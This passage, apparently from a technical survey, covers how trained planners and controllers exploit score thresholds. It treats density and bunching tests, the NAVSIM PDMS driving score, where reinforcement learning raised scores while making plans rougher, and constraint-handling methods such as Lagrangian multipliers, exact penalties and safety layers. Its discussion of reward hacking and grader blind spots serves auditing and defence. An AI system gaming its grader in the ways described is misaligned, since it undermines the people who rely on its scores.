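Later tests remove some of the practical difficulties. *Simple Local Polynomial Density Estimators* (2018) introduces a test that uses the raw observations instead of a histogram, and lists others, including an exact binomial version of the even-split count. Rounded data are a problem for all tests that assume a continuous quantity, and *Manipulation testing based on Benford's Law for discrete scores* (2026) argues that this assumption is often inadequate in practice. *Donor's Deferral and Return Behavior* (2019) suggests a test by Frandsen (2017) for quantities with a moderate number of distinct values, which would suit a simulator that records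 distance only to the nearest half-metre.

Some rules depend on two quantities. A time-to-collision rule depends on the gap and the closing speed, so its cutoff is a line on a plot of one against the other. *Manipulation Testing in Boundary Discontinuity Designs* (2026) extends the even-split idea to such cutoffs. Its test takes a fixed number of observations nearest the line and checks, stretch by stretch, whether about half lie on each side. A planner that clustered only at high speed would show an imbalance in one stretch, which pooling the data could dilute.

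### Measuring the size of a cluster

A density test shows whether there is a break, but an auditor also wants to know how much behaviour the rule has shifted. Economists face the same question with taxes, because people who can adjust their reported income tend to bunch where the tax schedule changes. McCrary notes that Saez used the break in reported incomes to measure tax avoidance. Methods that infer people's responsiveness from the amount of bunching are called *bunching estimators*.

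Economists distinguish two kinds of tax threshold. At a *kink* the tax rate on the next unit of income changes, while at a *notch* the whole tax bill jumps. These correspond to kinks and jumps in a grader's score. A notch should leave a gap in the distribution of incomes just above it, because earning slightly more there greatly increases the tax bill. *Weak Identification in Bunching Designs* (2026) credits Kleven and Waseem (2013) with using this missing mass to study frictions, the obstacles that stop people from adjusting their income exactly. For a learner, the episodes that remain just beyond a jump give similar information about noise and imperfect training.

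The usual method requires an estimate of how the data would have looked without the threshold. *Better Bunching, Nicer Notching* (2021) describes a common approach, which Kleven summarized in a 2016 survey. The researcher fits a smooth polynomial curve to the histogram, leaving out a window around the threshold, and uses the curve to estimate the counts inside that window. The bunching mass is the excess of the observed counts over the curve.

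Suppose the curve predicts 60 episodes in each 1 km/h bin near a speed limit, and the bin just below the limit holds 180. The excess is 120 episodes, the same number the curve predicts in the first 2 km/h above the limit. If the excess came from that range, the rule has lowered the speed of drives that would otherwise have exceeded the limit by up to 2 km/h. An economist would convert this distance into an elasticity, the percentage change in income for a given percentage change in the after-tax rate, but an auditor can leave it in km/h.

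The curve is the weak point because a cluster caused by the threshold and a natural hump in the same place can produce identical histograms. *Causal Inference under Kink Bunching* (2024) restates a result by Blomquist and colleagues that, with a single kink and no restriction on the shape of the missing density, the data are not enough to separate that shape from the size of the response. *Better Bunching, Nicer Notching* gives an example in which the polynomial fits perfectly but the method still gets both the missing density and the bunching mass wrong. Frictions add to the problem by spreading the cluster over a range around the threshold, much as execution noise does.

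Economists usually can't observe how behaviour would be distributed without the threshold, so they need outside information to estimate it. Goff (2022), in *Partial Identification from Bunching at Kinks and Notches*, restricts the shape of the distribution and derives a range of possible answers, which widens when the bunching is diffuse. The restrictions can be checked against a threshold that has moved or a comparison group. *Causal Inference under Kink Bunching* uses a placebo group that does not face the kink. Grader auditors can observe the distribution directly by deleting the rule and retraining the learner.

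### Moving the cutoff

Something other than the score can cause a break at the cutoff. For example, if a delivery robot has a mechanical governor set to 10 km/h and the graded limit is also 10 km/h, any policy that drives fast will produce a break there.

Early termination is easier to overlook. Many simulators save computing time by ending an episode as soon as the learner breaks a rule. If the log then omits the final step, it contains no values beyond the cutoff, and even a policy that moves at random shows a perfect break. Ending the episode removes data outside the cutoff but does not add any just inside. If the reference system also has 180 episodes in the bin just inside, there is no excess to explain, but comparing only the two sides of the cutoff would not show this.

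Moving the cutoff and retraining separates these explanations because they predict different results. Suppose the designer lowers the graded limit from 10 to 8 km/h:

| Cause of the break at 10 | After the graded limit moves to 8 |
|---|---|
| The learner responds to the score | The cluster moves to just below 8 |
| A governor holds the robot at 10 | The governor's limit stays at 10, and a new cluster forms near 8 only if the learner responds to the score |
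| Episodes end at 10 | The break stays at 10 if termination stays there, and moves to 8 if termination moves too |

The last row can be misleading because, in much simulator code, a single setting controls both the penalty and the termination, and changing it moves the break under any policy. The auditor should change only the penalty, or switch termination off while logging.

Changing the grader's limit only at evaluation proves little, because a trained policy will not react to the change unless it receives the limit as an input. A planner that reads speed limits from a map does receive it, so the auditor can edit the map instead of retraining the planner.

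The cutoff should move by several times the execution noise, or the old and new clusters will overlap. Tightening and loosening it test different things. If the cluster follows a tighter limit, the rule can restrain the learner. If it also follows a looser one, the learner still gains when the limit is relaxed. If it stays put when the limit loosens, something else now holds the behaviour back. Each setting needs several training runs, since two runs under the same grader can settle in different places.

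Re-scoring takes less work. The auditor keeps the recorded behaviour fixed, replaces the pass/fail verdict with a measure that varies with slack, and checks whether the ranking of systems changes. If one planner beats another only under the pass/fail rule, its advantage depends on the rule not counting differences in slack. Re-scoring does not predict how a learner trained on the new measure would behave.

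### The cutoffs in NAVSIM

Driving planners are a good test case because developers train them on the same score that ranks them. The score of the NAVSIM benchmark, as *NAVSIM* (2024) defines it, is

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

PDMS stands for Predictive Driver Model Score and is named after the rule-based planner that first used it. The grader computes it for each four-second scene and averages the scores across scenes.

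| Term | Role | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| NC, no at-fault collision | Gate | 0 after hitting a road user, 0.5 after hitting a static object |
| DAC, drivable area | Gate | 0 if any corner of the car leaves the area |
| EP, progress | Weight 5, graded | Distance along the route as a share of what a rule-based planner could safely cover, capped at 1 |
| TTC, time-to-collision | Weight 5, pass/fail | 0 if the projected time falls below 1 second at any step |
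| C, comfort | Weight 2, pass/fail | 0 if the car breaks any comfort limit at any step |

Besides the 8.37 m/s³ limit on total jerk, *iPad* lists a comfort limit of 4.13 m/s³ for jerk along the direction of travel. The acceleration limits are 2.40 m/s² forward, 4.05 m/s² when braking and 4.89 m/s² sideways. Yaw rate is limited to 0.95 rad/s and yaw acceleration to 1.93 rad/s².

The weights determine how much extra progress offsets a given risk of failing each rule. Suppose a bolder plan raises progress by x, on a scale from 0 to 1, but adds a probability p of failing one of the rules. If the rule is time-to-collision, the plan raises the average score whenever x exceeds p, because the two terms have equal weight. For comfort, x only has to exceed 0.4p. Failing a gate loses the whole score, so at a score of about 0.95, x has to exceed 2.3p. Raising the target score in *FlowR2A* increased progress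 but lowered the time-to-collision score, and the two changes nearly cancelled out.

Planners under this score therefore have an incentive to operate near the limits of the time-to-collision rule and the drivable area. *FlowR2A* reports that high-reward actions tend to lie on the boundary of the hard constraints. It also reports that, without its corrections, asking the planner for a higher score made it more aggressive and lowered its overall performance. This would be expected if the best-scoring plans lie close to the limits and an imprecise planner overshoots them. The evidence is indirect, however, because a fall in performance does not show how the slack (the distance between a plan and each limit) is distributed.

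Comfort is different because almost every planner passes. In NAVSIM's own tests, a car that kept its speed and heading scored 100 percent on comfort and 20.6 overall. *Code WAM* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists 19 recent planners, 18 of which score at least 99.3 percent on comfort. Pass rates this uniform cannot separate planners or show whether the ride has become rougher.

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) describes EPDMS, a later, extended version of the score. EPDMS adds gates for driving direction and traffic lights, and weighted terms for lane keeping and further kinds of comfort. It also waives a penalty when the human driver in the recording broke the same rule.

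NAVSIM runs *open-loop* tests, in which a planner commits to one plan and the other road users replay their recorded movements. The nuPlan simulator, whose score NAVSIM reimplements, also runs *closed-loop* tests, in which the planner keeps issuing new plans as its own movements change the situation. Users can change the thresholds inside each term of NAVSIM's score, so a moved-cutoff experiment would need new training runs but not a new grader.

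### Planners before and after training on the score

In *When the Score Becomes the Target*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) studied how driving changes when developers optimize these scores. They compared pairs of released planners, usually one version trained to imitate human drivers and a later version trained further by reinforcement learning on PDMS or a similar reward. They ran both on the same scenes, scored the driving and measured the motion directly.

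Two of their measures describe how smooth a plan is. *Heading jitter* is the total, in radians, of how much the plan's turning changes from one waypoint to the next. *Smoothing displacement* is the furthest any waypoint moves, in metres, when averaged with its neighbours. Each cell below gives the value before and after reinforcement learning.

| Planner | PDMS | Heading jitter | Smoothing displacement |
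|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 0.863 → 0.905 | 0.50 → 1.69 | 0.105 → 0.288 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | 0.869 → 0.903 | 0.64 → 1.56 | 0.109 → 0.281 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.879 → 0.905 | 0.48 → 0.55 | 0.116 → 0.212 |
| DiffusionDrive v1 → v2 | 0.881 → 0.909 | 0.62 → 1.99 | 0.103 → 0.387 |
| NoRD | 0.738 → 0.846 | 0.99 → 0.78 | 0.157 → 0.126 |

All five planners' scores rose. Four of the planners produced rougher plans, but the fifth, NoRD, produced smoother ones. This may be because NoRD chooses from a fixed set of trajectories taken from human driving, though Zhu and colleagues did not test that explanation. NoRD also started from a much lower score, so it had more room to improve without making its plans rougher.

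The comfort rule detected hardly any of this, failing 410 of 291,504 combinations of planner and scene, or 0.14 percent. The researchers also divided each peak value by its limit and took the largest ratio in each scene. On a set of difficult scenes, these ratios averaged between 0.32 and 0.38 for both versions of DiffusionDrive and for the human drivers, so even the version with the roughest plans typically used about a third of the permitted range.

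Much of the plan's roughness never reached the grader, because the controller that makes NAVSIM's simulated car follow the plan smooths out abrupt changes. After reinforcement learning, ReCogDrive-2B's peak planned acceleration rose from 1.14 to 2.84 m/s², but the simulated car's peak acceleration along its direction of travel rose only from 0.88 to 1.20 m/s². The sideways-acceleration check cannot fail, because the motion model always outputs zero for it.

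Zhu and colleagues then edited the plans to measure how much the roughness affected the score. Smoothing the waypoints of DiffusionDrive v2 removed 70 percent of its heading jitter on the difficult scenes and changed PDMS by −0.003. On a second set of scenes, smoothing removed 74 percent of the jitter and changed PDMS by +0.007. Neither change was distinguishable from zero. For Qwen-Drive, smoothing the speeds along the planned path cut the largest planned speed change from 2.46 to 1.31 m/s² and lowered the score by 0.0002.

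The nuPlan tests measured executed motion over whole 15-second drives, using the planner Plan-R1, whose reward also treats comfort as pass/fail. Reinforcement learning raised the planner's closed-loop score from 0.855 to 0.889 when other traffic replayed recordings, and from 0.810 to 0.877 when other traffic reacted. The average peak jerk along the direction of travel also rose, by 18 percent with replayed traffic (from 0.765 to 0.901 m/s³) and by 24 percent with reactive traffic (from 0.845 to 1.051 m/s³). The limit is 4.13 m/s³, so the average peak rose from about a fifth of the limit to about a quarter at most. The comfort pass rate showed no reliable change with replayed traffic and fell from 99.6 to 98.7 percent with reactive traffic.

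The later version of Plan-R1 also left the road less often, kept to speed limits better and made more progress, and its successive plans agreed more closely. A passenger might reasonably prefer it despite the extra jerk.

### Re-scoring with continuous comfort

To find out whether the pass/fail rule had flattered DiffusionDrive v2, Zhu and colleagues re-scored its recorded output, along with v1's and the human drivers', using three continuous versions of comfort. All three start from the ratio r of each peak to its limit:

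- The *worst-channel margin* is 1 minus the largest r, or zero if a limit is broken.
- The *sigmoid* passes the same margin through an S-shaped curve centred on the limit: 1 / (1 + e^(−(1 − r)/0.1)), with r the largest ratio.
- The *mean margin* averages 1 − r over all seven limits, counting broken ones as zero.

| Comfort term | v1 | v2 | Human | Share of v2's lead over v1 that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
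| Pass/fail | 0.704 | 0.733 | 0.899 | 100% |
| Worst-channel margin | 0.662 | 0.680 | 0.846 | 65% |
| Sigmoid | 0.704 | 0.732 | 0.898 | 97% |
| Mean margin | 0.690 | 0.714 | 0.881 | 83% |

These figures are for the difficult scenes. The ranking did not change on those scenes or on a second set, where v2 kept 75, 98 and 87 percent of its lead. Most of the gain from v1 to v2 therefore did not come from differences in executed comfort. The worst-channel margin still removes a third of the lead, so there was a real difference between the two planners that the crisp rule did not capture.

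The sigmoid changes so little because it is nearly flat where the planners operate. It gives 0.999 at a third of the limit and falls to 0.73 only at nine-tenths. A continuous rule that slopes mainly near the cutoff is almost as poor as a crisp rule at distinguishing behaviours deep inside the passing region.

All three versions measure the car's motion after the controller has smoothed it, so they also miss roughness in the plans themselves. The extended score partly detects this roughness with a check that compares the motion two consecutive plans would produce, under much tighter limits, such as 0.5 m/s³ for the typical difference in jerk. On the original difficult scenes, ReCogDrive-2B's pass rate on this check fell from 76 to 33 percent after reinforcement learning, ReCogDrive-8B's from 77 to 20, and Qwen-Drive's from 81 to 34. NoRD's rose from 60 to 65. The drops show how far consistency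 between plans can deteriorate when it is not scored. They do not show that the original limits were too loose, because those limits concern the comfort of a single ride.

### Drift inside the passing region

These averages show no sign of clustering at the comfort limits. A cluster would put many scenes at 90 or 95 percent of a limit and far fewer just beyond it, but the average here is about a third of the limit. An average cannot rule out a small cluster. With a mean ratio of 0.35, up to 35 percent of scenes could in principle sit exactly at a limit, so an auditor would still need the histogram. A large cluster is unlikely, however, because the human drivers' averages fall in the same narrow range as the trained planners' and almost no scene fails.

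Plan-R1's jerk instead shows *drift*, in which the whole distribution shifts within the passing region. Clustering comes from a positive shadow price on the limit, whereas drift needs only a range where the score is flat. The learner may move within that range because another term rewards the change, or because nothing in the score discourages it. In the second case, the limit's shadow price is zero and the movement may have no purpose.

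DiffusionDrive v2's jittery plans look like the second case. Smoothing away most of the jitter did not measurably lower the score, as it should have if the jitter had been raising it. Roughness that does not raise the score is not threshold gaming by the definition used here, even if it is bad for passengers or the controller. However, the smoothing test used the finished planner, and jitter could have helped earlier in training. Nobody has smoothed Plan-R1's plans in the same way, so its extra jerk could be either a tradeoff for progress or a side effect.

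A planner that selects by PDMS alone also cannot distinguish smooth plans from jittery ones when they tie for the highest score. DiffusionDrive v2 generates 800 candidate plans per scene. In 274 of 450 difficult scenes, several candidates with different amounts of jitter tied for the highest PDMS, and an average tie contained about 147 plans. Within these ties, heading jitter ranged from 0.43 to 7.29 radians.

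The tests earlier in the audit would miss drift of this kind. With hardly any observations near the cutoff, a density test has nothing to compare, and a bunching estimator finds no excess. Tightening the jerk limit from 4.13 to 3.5 would probably not change Plan-R1's typical drive either. An auditor can find drift by measuring slack on the same scenes before and after training and reporting the change in its average and spread. This comparison does not involve the cutoff, so it works just as well for quantities that no rule covers, such as driving direction, which has zero weight in PDMS. Zhu and colleagues built 42 pairs of plans that differed mainly in whether the car used the wrong side of the road. The cars on the wrong side travelled an average of 8.8 metres against the traffic direction, but the mean scores of the two groups differed by 0.00002.

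Drift that looks harmless when a controller tracks the plan can lower scores when the car follows the plan exactly. Zhu and colleagues tested five planners, each with and without optimization, in a simulator where the planner issues a new plan every half-second. They ran the simulator both with a controller tracking each plan, as in NAVSIM, and with the car moving exactly as planned. With the controller, optimization raised every planner's score. Without the controller, ReCogDrive-2B's gain of 0.218 became a loss of 0.236, ReCogDrive-8B's gain of 0.158 became a loss of 0.200, and Qwen-Drive's gain of 0.136 became a loss of 0.388. Qwen-Drive left the road in 111 of 288 scenes after reinforcement learning, up from 26 before. NoRD and TOAD, a planner that searches for high-scoring plans at test time, improved in both conditions.

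The controller may have been filtering out faults in the plans that, once it was removed, built up over repeated replanning. The researchers have not isolated which faults matter, and they used short scenes chosen because an earlier planner had failed on them. For a single fixed plan, removing the controller barely changed Qwen-Drive's score, so the damage depended on feedback from one plan to the next. An auditor should therefore log both the requested and the executed motion, especially if the real vehicle's controller will differ from the grader's.

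Deciding whether drift does harm requires a measure of quality from outside the grader. In *DriveJudge*, Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026) asked people whether clips of human driving were reasonable in context, then tested how well the extended NAVSIM score separated the reasonable clips from the others. When one clip of each kind was compared, the score ranked the reasonable one higher about 58 percent of the time, against 50 percent for guessing. They had deliberately chosen situations where human drivers score badly, such as edging out of a lane to pass an obstacle, so the rules may do better on ordinary roads. On clips like these, though, a change in slack is poor evidence of better or worse driving until someone has checked it against human judgement or physical harm.

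## Enforcing a limit or pricing its violation

When a learner exploits a threshold, the designer can either forbid violations or penalise them. Under a penalty, the learner can still violate the limit whenever it gains more than it loses. A grader on its own can only penalise, because it only outputs a score. Even a gate that sets the score to zero is only a very large penalty. To forbid violations, the designer needs either a training method that handles the limit separately from the score or software that corrects actions before the machine carries them out.

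### A budget for violations

The standard way to state a limit separately from the score is the *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP). To the usual states, actions and rewards, a CMDP adds a *cost* at each step, which measures violation, and a budget d for the total. The problem is then to

maximize J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

where π is the policy, J_R its average total reward per episode and J_C its average total cost.

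*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) uses the Safety-Gymnasium speed-limit tasks, with episodes of up to 1,000 steps and a budget of 25 steps over the limit. Suppose the vehicle from the earlier example, with a limit of 10, a top speed of 15 and one point per unit of speed, had the same budget and could change speed instantly. Its best plan would be to drive at 15 for 25 steps and at 10 for the other 975, which earns 10,125 points instead of 10,000. Driving at 11 uses as much of the budget as driving at 15, so the vehicle has no reason to exceed the limit only slightly. It could also keep to 10 in 39 drives out of 40 and do the whole of the fortieth at 15. It would still average 25 steps over the limit and 125 extra points per drive.

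The budget restricts only an average, so single steps and even whole episodes can go far over the limit. In Tetteh and Fleming's illustration, 90 of 100 episodes cost nothing and the other ten cost 100 each. The average of 10 is well within the budget, but each of those ten episodes costs four times the budget. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point about isolated unsafe actions, and proposes converting the remaining budget into a limit on each action while the system runs. A designer can also set a limit for every step from the start. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) notes that a low cost at one step then cannot make up for an excess at another.

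Tetteh and Fleming measured how large the gap between average and worst case can be. They trained five standard algorithms on navigation tasks with hazards to avoid, and found that the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes was 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. All but one combination of algorithm and task also exceeded the budget on average. The exception had an average cost of 19 and a worst-tenth cost of 139, and it barely performed the task. Stricter constraints did not help on these tasks, because the reward collapsed before the worst episodes came within budget. On the easier speed-limit tasks, Tetteh and Fleming's own method kept the worst tenth within budget in every run for three of the four robots. They suggest this is possible when a policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and well rewarded.

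### Letting training set the price

Most methods for solving a CMDP turn the budget back into a charge and adjust the charge during training. They work with the *Lagrangian*,

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d),

in which the multiplier λ is the price of one unit of cost. Training alternates between improving the policy at the current price and updating the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)),

where η is a small step size. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes λ as a learned price of violation, which rises while the cost is over budget and can fall once the policy is safely below it. If the process settles with the budget exactly used up, λ is the budget's shadow price.

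The penalty rate λ may not settle. Suppose the vehicle loses λ in reward per unit of speed above 10, and the limit allows an average excess of 0.5. The best speed is 15 if λ is below 1 and 10 if λ is above 1, so a vehicle that adapts at once switches between the two. λ rises by 4.5η in a round at 15 and falls by 0.5η in a round at 10, so it hovers around 1 and the vehicle spends one round in ten at 15. Its excess over training averages 0.5, but it never drives at 10.5. If the engineer stops training during a round at 15, the finished policy drives at 15.

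Real learners adapt more gradually, but they can oscillate for a related reason. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) explains that the multiplier responds to accumulated past violations, so it lags behind the changing policy. A common remedy, which the textbook also describes, is to make the multiplier also respond to the current violation and its trend.

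In *Value constrained model-free continuous control* (2019), Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot to use as little power as possible while maintaining a minimum speed. With a single multiplier and a minimum of 0.5 m/s, the robot swung between moving too slowly and moving too fast before it eventually converged. It followed the target more closely when a neural network chose a separate multiplier for each state. However, *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that such networks can wrongly penalize safe states near a hazard and make the oscillation worse.

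The robot with state-dependent multipliers averaged only 0.01 to 0.05 m/s above the minimum speed, for minimums from 0.1 to 0.5 m/s. Bohez and colleagues also tried a reward that stopped growing at the target speed, with a fixed weight on power. For a target of 0.3 m/s, four weights gave average speeds of 0, 0.36, 0.46 and 0.54 m/s, compared with 0.34 m/s for the state-dependent multipliers.

A second experiment shows what happens when a limit is not active. Bohez and colleagues required simulated humanoids to earn an average reward of at least 0.9 out of 1 with as little effort as possible. In the second half of each episode, the walking humanoid earned 0.903, whereas one trained on reward alone earned 0.984. Walking more slowly saves effort, so the limit kept the reward from falling further. The limit was not active for the standing humanoid, which earned 0.998, probably because standing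 badly saves little effort. These averages show roughly where behaviour settled but not how tightly it clustered.

### When a charge reproduces the limit

A designer can also set a fixed penalty in advance by subtracting w · max(0, g(x) − c) from the score, where g(x) is the graded quantity, c the limit and w the penalty per unit of excess. This is called an *exact penalty* because a finite w gives the same solution as a hard limit, provided that w exceeds the limit's shadow price. *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2025) proves a version of this result for the problem that its training method solves at each update. The proof relies on that problem being concave (having no separate peaks), which is not guaranteed for a neural network's full training problem.

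For the vehicle, the shadow price is 1. With w = 1.5, driving at 15 earns 15 − 7.5 = 7.5 points, so the vehicle stays at 10. With w = 0.8, driving at 15 earns 11 points, so the vehicle exceeds the limit despite the penalty. With w = 1, every speed from 10 to 15 earns 10 points.

The shape of the penalty also matters. Engineers often square the excess to make the penalty smooth, but *CSPO* (2026) points out that a quadratic penalty typically matches the hard limit only as its weight goes to infinity. A penalty of w(x − 10)² is almost zero for very small excesses, so the vehicle settles at 10 + 1/(2w), which is 10.5 for w = 1 and 10.05 for w = 10. The cluster then forms just outside the limit, so an auditor who plots only passing behaviour will miss it.

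Noise makes even the linear charge inexact. Suppose the vehicle's actual speed again varies around its intended speed. Intending to drive one unit faster earns 1 point, and adds w multiplied by the probability of being over the limit. The two balance when that probability is 1/w. With a standard deviation of 0.5, this gives:

| Charge w | Share of time over the limit | Best intended speed |
|---|---|---|
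| 1.25 | 80% | 10.42 |
| 2 | 50% | 10.00 |
| 10 | 10% | 9.36 |
| 100 | 1% | 8.84 |

In general, the share of time over the limit equals the shadow price divided by the charge. This share does not depend on the amount of noise or the shape of its distribution, although the best speed depends on both. A designer who knows the shadow price can therefore set the violation rate by choosing the charge. A charge only slightly above the shadow price would keep a perfect controller within the limit, but a noisy one would still exceed it most of the time. A hard limit on the intended speed does no better than w = 2, since the vehicle would again aim at 10.

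*CSPO* warns that large penalty weights make training noisier and can make the learner too cautious. A fixed penalty also takes no account of the budget. Tetteh and Fleming's method used fixed penalties in the speed-limit tasks, and its average costs ended up between 0 and 2.4, far below the budget of 25.

### Correcting the action

Software between the policy and the machine can enforce a limit at every step. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, introduced a *safety layer* that replaces each action that would break a limit with the nearest action that would not. Mathematicians call this operation *projection*. The layer needs a model of how actions affect the graded quantity, and Dalal and colleagues learned a simple one from random actions:

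next value ≈ current value + g · a,

where a is the action and g the sensitivity to it in the current state. If the policy proposes action u and the limit is C, the corrected action is

a = u − k · g, with k = max(0, (current value + g · u − C) / (g · g)).

For example, if a vehicle at speed 9 proposes to accelerate by 4 under a limit of 10, with g = 1, then k is 3 and the vehicle accelerates by 1. The formula assumes that at most one limit requires a correction at a time.

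Dalal and colleagues tested the layer on four tasks that involved steering a simulated ball or spaceship between walls. In ten training runs per task, the layer prevented every collision from the start of training. Penalties for approaching the walls did not prevent all collisions, whichever of six widths the researchers chose for the penalty zone. Setting the layer's enforced limit slightly inside the walls, to allow for inertia, helped it prevent collisions.

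*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) notes that projection concentrates the executed actions in a spike on the boundary of the permitted set. Even a policy that acts at random will produce this spike, and the spike will move whenever the enforced limit moves, so the moved-cutoff test cannot show whether the learner is responding to the score. The auditor should also log the proposed actions and report how often and how far the projection layer corrects them.

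The corrections also make different proposals earn the same reward. Whether the policy proposes a speed of 11 or 15, the vehicle drives at 10, so the reward doesn't favour the more moderate proposal. Markgraf and colleagues call this *action aliasing*. The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty proportional to the squared size of the correction, which encourages the policy to propose permitted actions. Markgraf and colleagues tested this penalty with two training methods. With A2C, a relative of PPO, it clearly helped in two balancing tasks and helped slightly in a building-energy task, but it slightly hurt performance in a navigation task where the best route runs close to obstacles.

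### Three treatments of a comfort limit

Two studies from November 2026 compare enforcing a limit with pricing its violation in simulated buildings. The first, by Chen and colleagues, whose measurement of a shadow price came up earlier, used the Smart Buildings Challenge, a competition in which one controller runs the heating and ventilation of previously unseen commercial buildings. The official score is a weighted sum of discomfort (0.6), energy cost (0.2) and carbon emissions (0.2), and lower is better.

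Their first controller used *model predictive control* (MPC), which plans with a model of the building, carries out the first step of the plan and then plans again. Here each plan was one step long. The researchers ran the controller with either a hard comfort limit or one of four penalties per degree outside the comfort band, changing nothing else. They tested it on 30 scenarios from the challenge's training set and on 48 other buildings. Scores are in thousandths, with the part due to discomfort in brackets.

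| Treatment of the comfort band | Training scenarios | Unseen buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Hard limit | 8.50 (0.16) | 11.06 (0.59) |
| Charge of 100,000 | 8.50 (0.16) | 11.06 (0.59) |
| Charge of 10,000 | 8.48 (0.16) | 11.49 (1.10) |
| Charge of 3,000 | 9.14 (1.04) | 52.97 (44.75) |
| Charge of 1,000 | 142.2 (137.5) | 630.9 (629.0) |

The highest charge reproduced the hard limit, as the theory predicts. Some discomfort remained even under the hard limit, because it applied to predicted temperatures and the comfort band was sometimes unreachable. When the charge was below the shadow price, the controller let temperatures leave the band and incurred the charge. The idealized vehicle switches from 10 to 15 at a single price, but this controller's behavior changed over a range of charges, presumably because the shadow price differs between buildings and hours.

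This variation also makes a tuned charge risky. The charge that did best on the training scenarios, 10,000, scored 0.2 percent better than the hard limit on those scenarios but 3.9 percent worse on the unseen buildings. Most buildings were unaffected. The loss came mainly from a few where comfort was more expensive to maintain, and it averaged 11.6 percent in Phoenix. A designer who cannot measure the shadow price at every site can set the charge far above any plausible value, but then it works like a hard limit.

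Whether comfort is worth enforcing depends on its weight in the score. The official weight is about four times the shadow price of 0.15, so meeting the limit raises the overall score. Chen and colleagues also re-scored the same runs with lower weights on comfort. At a weight of 0.06, a charge of 3,000 did 1.8 percent better than the hard limit, and at 0.006, a charge of 1,000 did 28 percent better. If a grader weights a requirement below its shadow price, a good optimizer should break the requirement, and the designer should not mistake this for a training failure.

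Chen and colleagues also trained PPO learners with either the official score as a fixed penalty, a Lagrangian multiplier on discomfort, or a projection layer. The table gives total loss in thousandths, with a separate measure of comfort loss in brackets. The first two rows average three runs, and the last two average two.

| Training steps | Fixed charge | Lagrangian | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
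| 50,000 | 92.3 (21.9) | 93.2 (21.3) | 61.4 (0.14) |
| 400,000 | 49.9 (5.7) | 46.6 (2.2) | 43.7 (0.10) |
| 1.2 million | 48.7 (10.1) | 37.8 (0.6) | 40.0 (0.12) |
| 3 million | 47.1 (21.2) | 28.0 (1.6) | 57.2 (0.13) |

The fixed penalty was four times the estimated shadow price, yet this learner never learned to keep rooms comfortable. The exact-penalty result describes the best policy but doesn't guarantee that training will find it. Chen and colleagues suspect that the signal was too weak, because all the zones in a building shared one reward and a single cold room barely changed it. So a penalty above the shadow price is necessary but may not be enough.

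The layer kept rooms comfortable from the start, so the projected learner could focus on saving energy. After about 1.3 million steps, however, its energy use and emissions began to rise, and kept rising in both runs. Chen and colleagues have not found the cause, but they suggest that training credited the action the policy proposed rather than the corrected action the building received. This fits the action aliasing that Markgraf and colleagues describe, and training included no penalty for corrections. But Markgraf and colleagues found that such a penalty helped only slightly in their own building task, so aliasing may not be the whole explanation.

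The Lagrangian learner was slow at first but had the lowest loss by the end. Its multiplier started at 1 and reached 61 in one run and 50 in the other, although 0.25 would have matched the shadow price measured with MPC. The multiplier kept rising because discomfort in training fell below the permitted level only when the simulated building was almost empty. The final multiplier is therefore not a reliable estimate of the shadow price. All three learners also did much worse than MPC with a hard limit, which scored 0.012 on the challenge's hidden test buildings. The best learner scored 0.035.

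### A limit that nobody can meet

In the second study, *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues, 2026), controllers ran the heat pump of a simulated house in Brussels with floor heating and no cooling. Each controller set the compressor's power every 15 minutes. The comfort band was centred on 22.5 °C and extended 0.5 to 3 degrees either side while the family was at home, and 3 to 10 degrees at other times.

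The soft versions minimized energy use plus a weight times the number of degrees outside the band, for twelve weights from 0.02 to 2. The hard version of MPC used a weight of 1,000, above the exact-penalty threshold. The learners were DDPG and SAC (soft actor-critic), a related method that also rewards randomness. Their hard versions used a Lagrangian multiplier, capped at 100, with a permitted violation of zero. The table compares the hard versions with the soft ones at a weight of 2. Energy is in kWh per square metre and violations are in kelvin-hours (one kelvin-hour is one degree outside the band for an hour). Both are averaged over three 14-day test periods.

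| Method | Soft: energy | Soft: violation | Hard: energy | Hard: violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPC | 2.16 | 6.5 | 2.30 | 4.3 |
| SAC | 2.11 | 13.1 | 2.81 | 7.5 |
| DDPG | 2.13 | 14.3 | 2.76 | 12.7 |

The hard version used about 7 percent more energy with MPC, 33 percent more with SAC and 30 percent more with DDPG. All three still violated the band. This was unavoidable because a period could begin with the house outside the band, and a house without cooling cannot lower its temperature on demand.

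This is also why the multiplier kept growing. With a permitted violation of zero, each update adds η times the estimated violation, which is never negative, so the multiplier can never fall. It reached the cap of 100 in all ten runs. The "hard" learners therefore finished training with a penalty weight of 100, fifty times the largest soft weight, and the 30 percent figure depends on where the researchers set the cap. When they trained SAC and DDPG with a fixed weight of 100 from the start, energy use was 3.10 and 2.83, and violations were 3.8 and 5.2 kelvin-hours. Both had fewer violations than the corresponding Lagrangian learner but used more energy.

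The soft versions show that avoiding each kelvin-hour of violation takes more energy as violations become rare. With the smallest weights, the optimal policy was never to heat, which left 2,390 kelvin-hours of violation. At weights between 0.05 and 0.4, avoiding one more kelvin-hour took at most 0.003 kWh per square metre. Going from a weight of 2 to the hard version took 0.069 kWh per square metre for each kelvin-hour avoided with MPC, and 0.39 with DDPG. A requirement like this therefore has no single shadow price, and reaching zero violations may take a hundred times more energy per kelvin-hour for the last violations than for the first.

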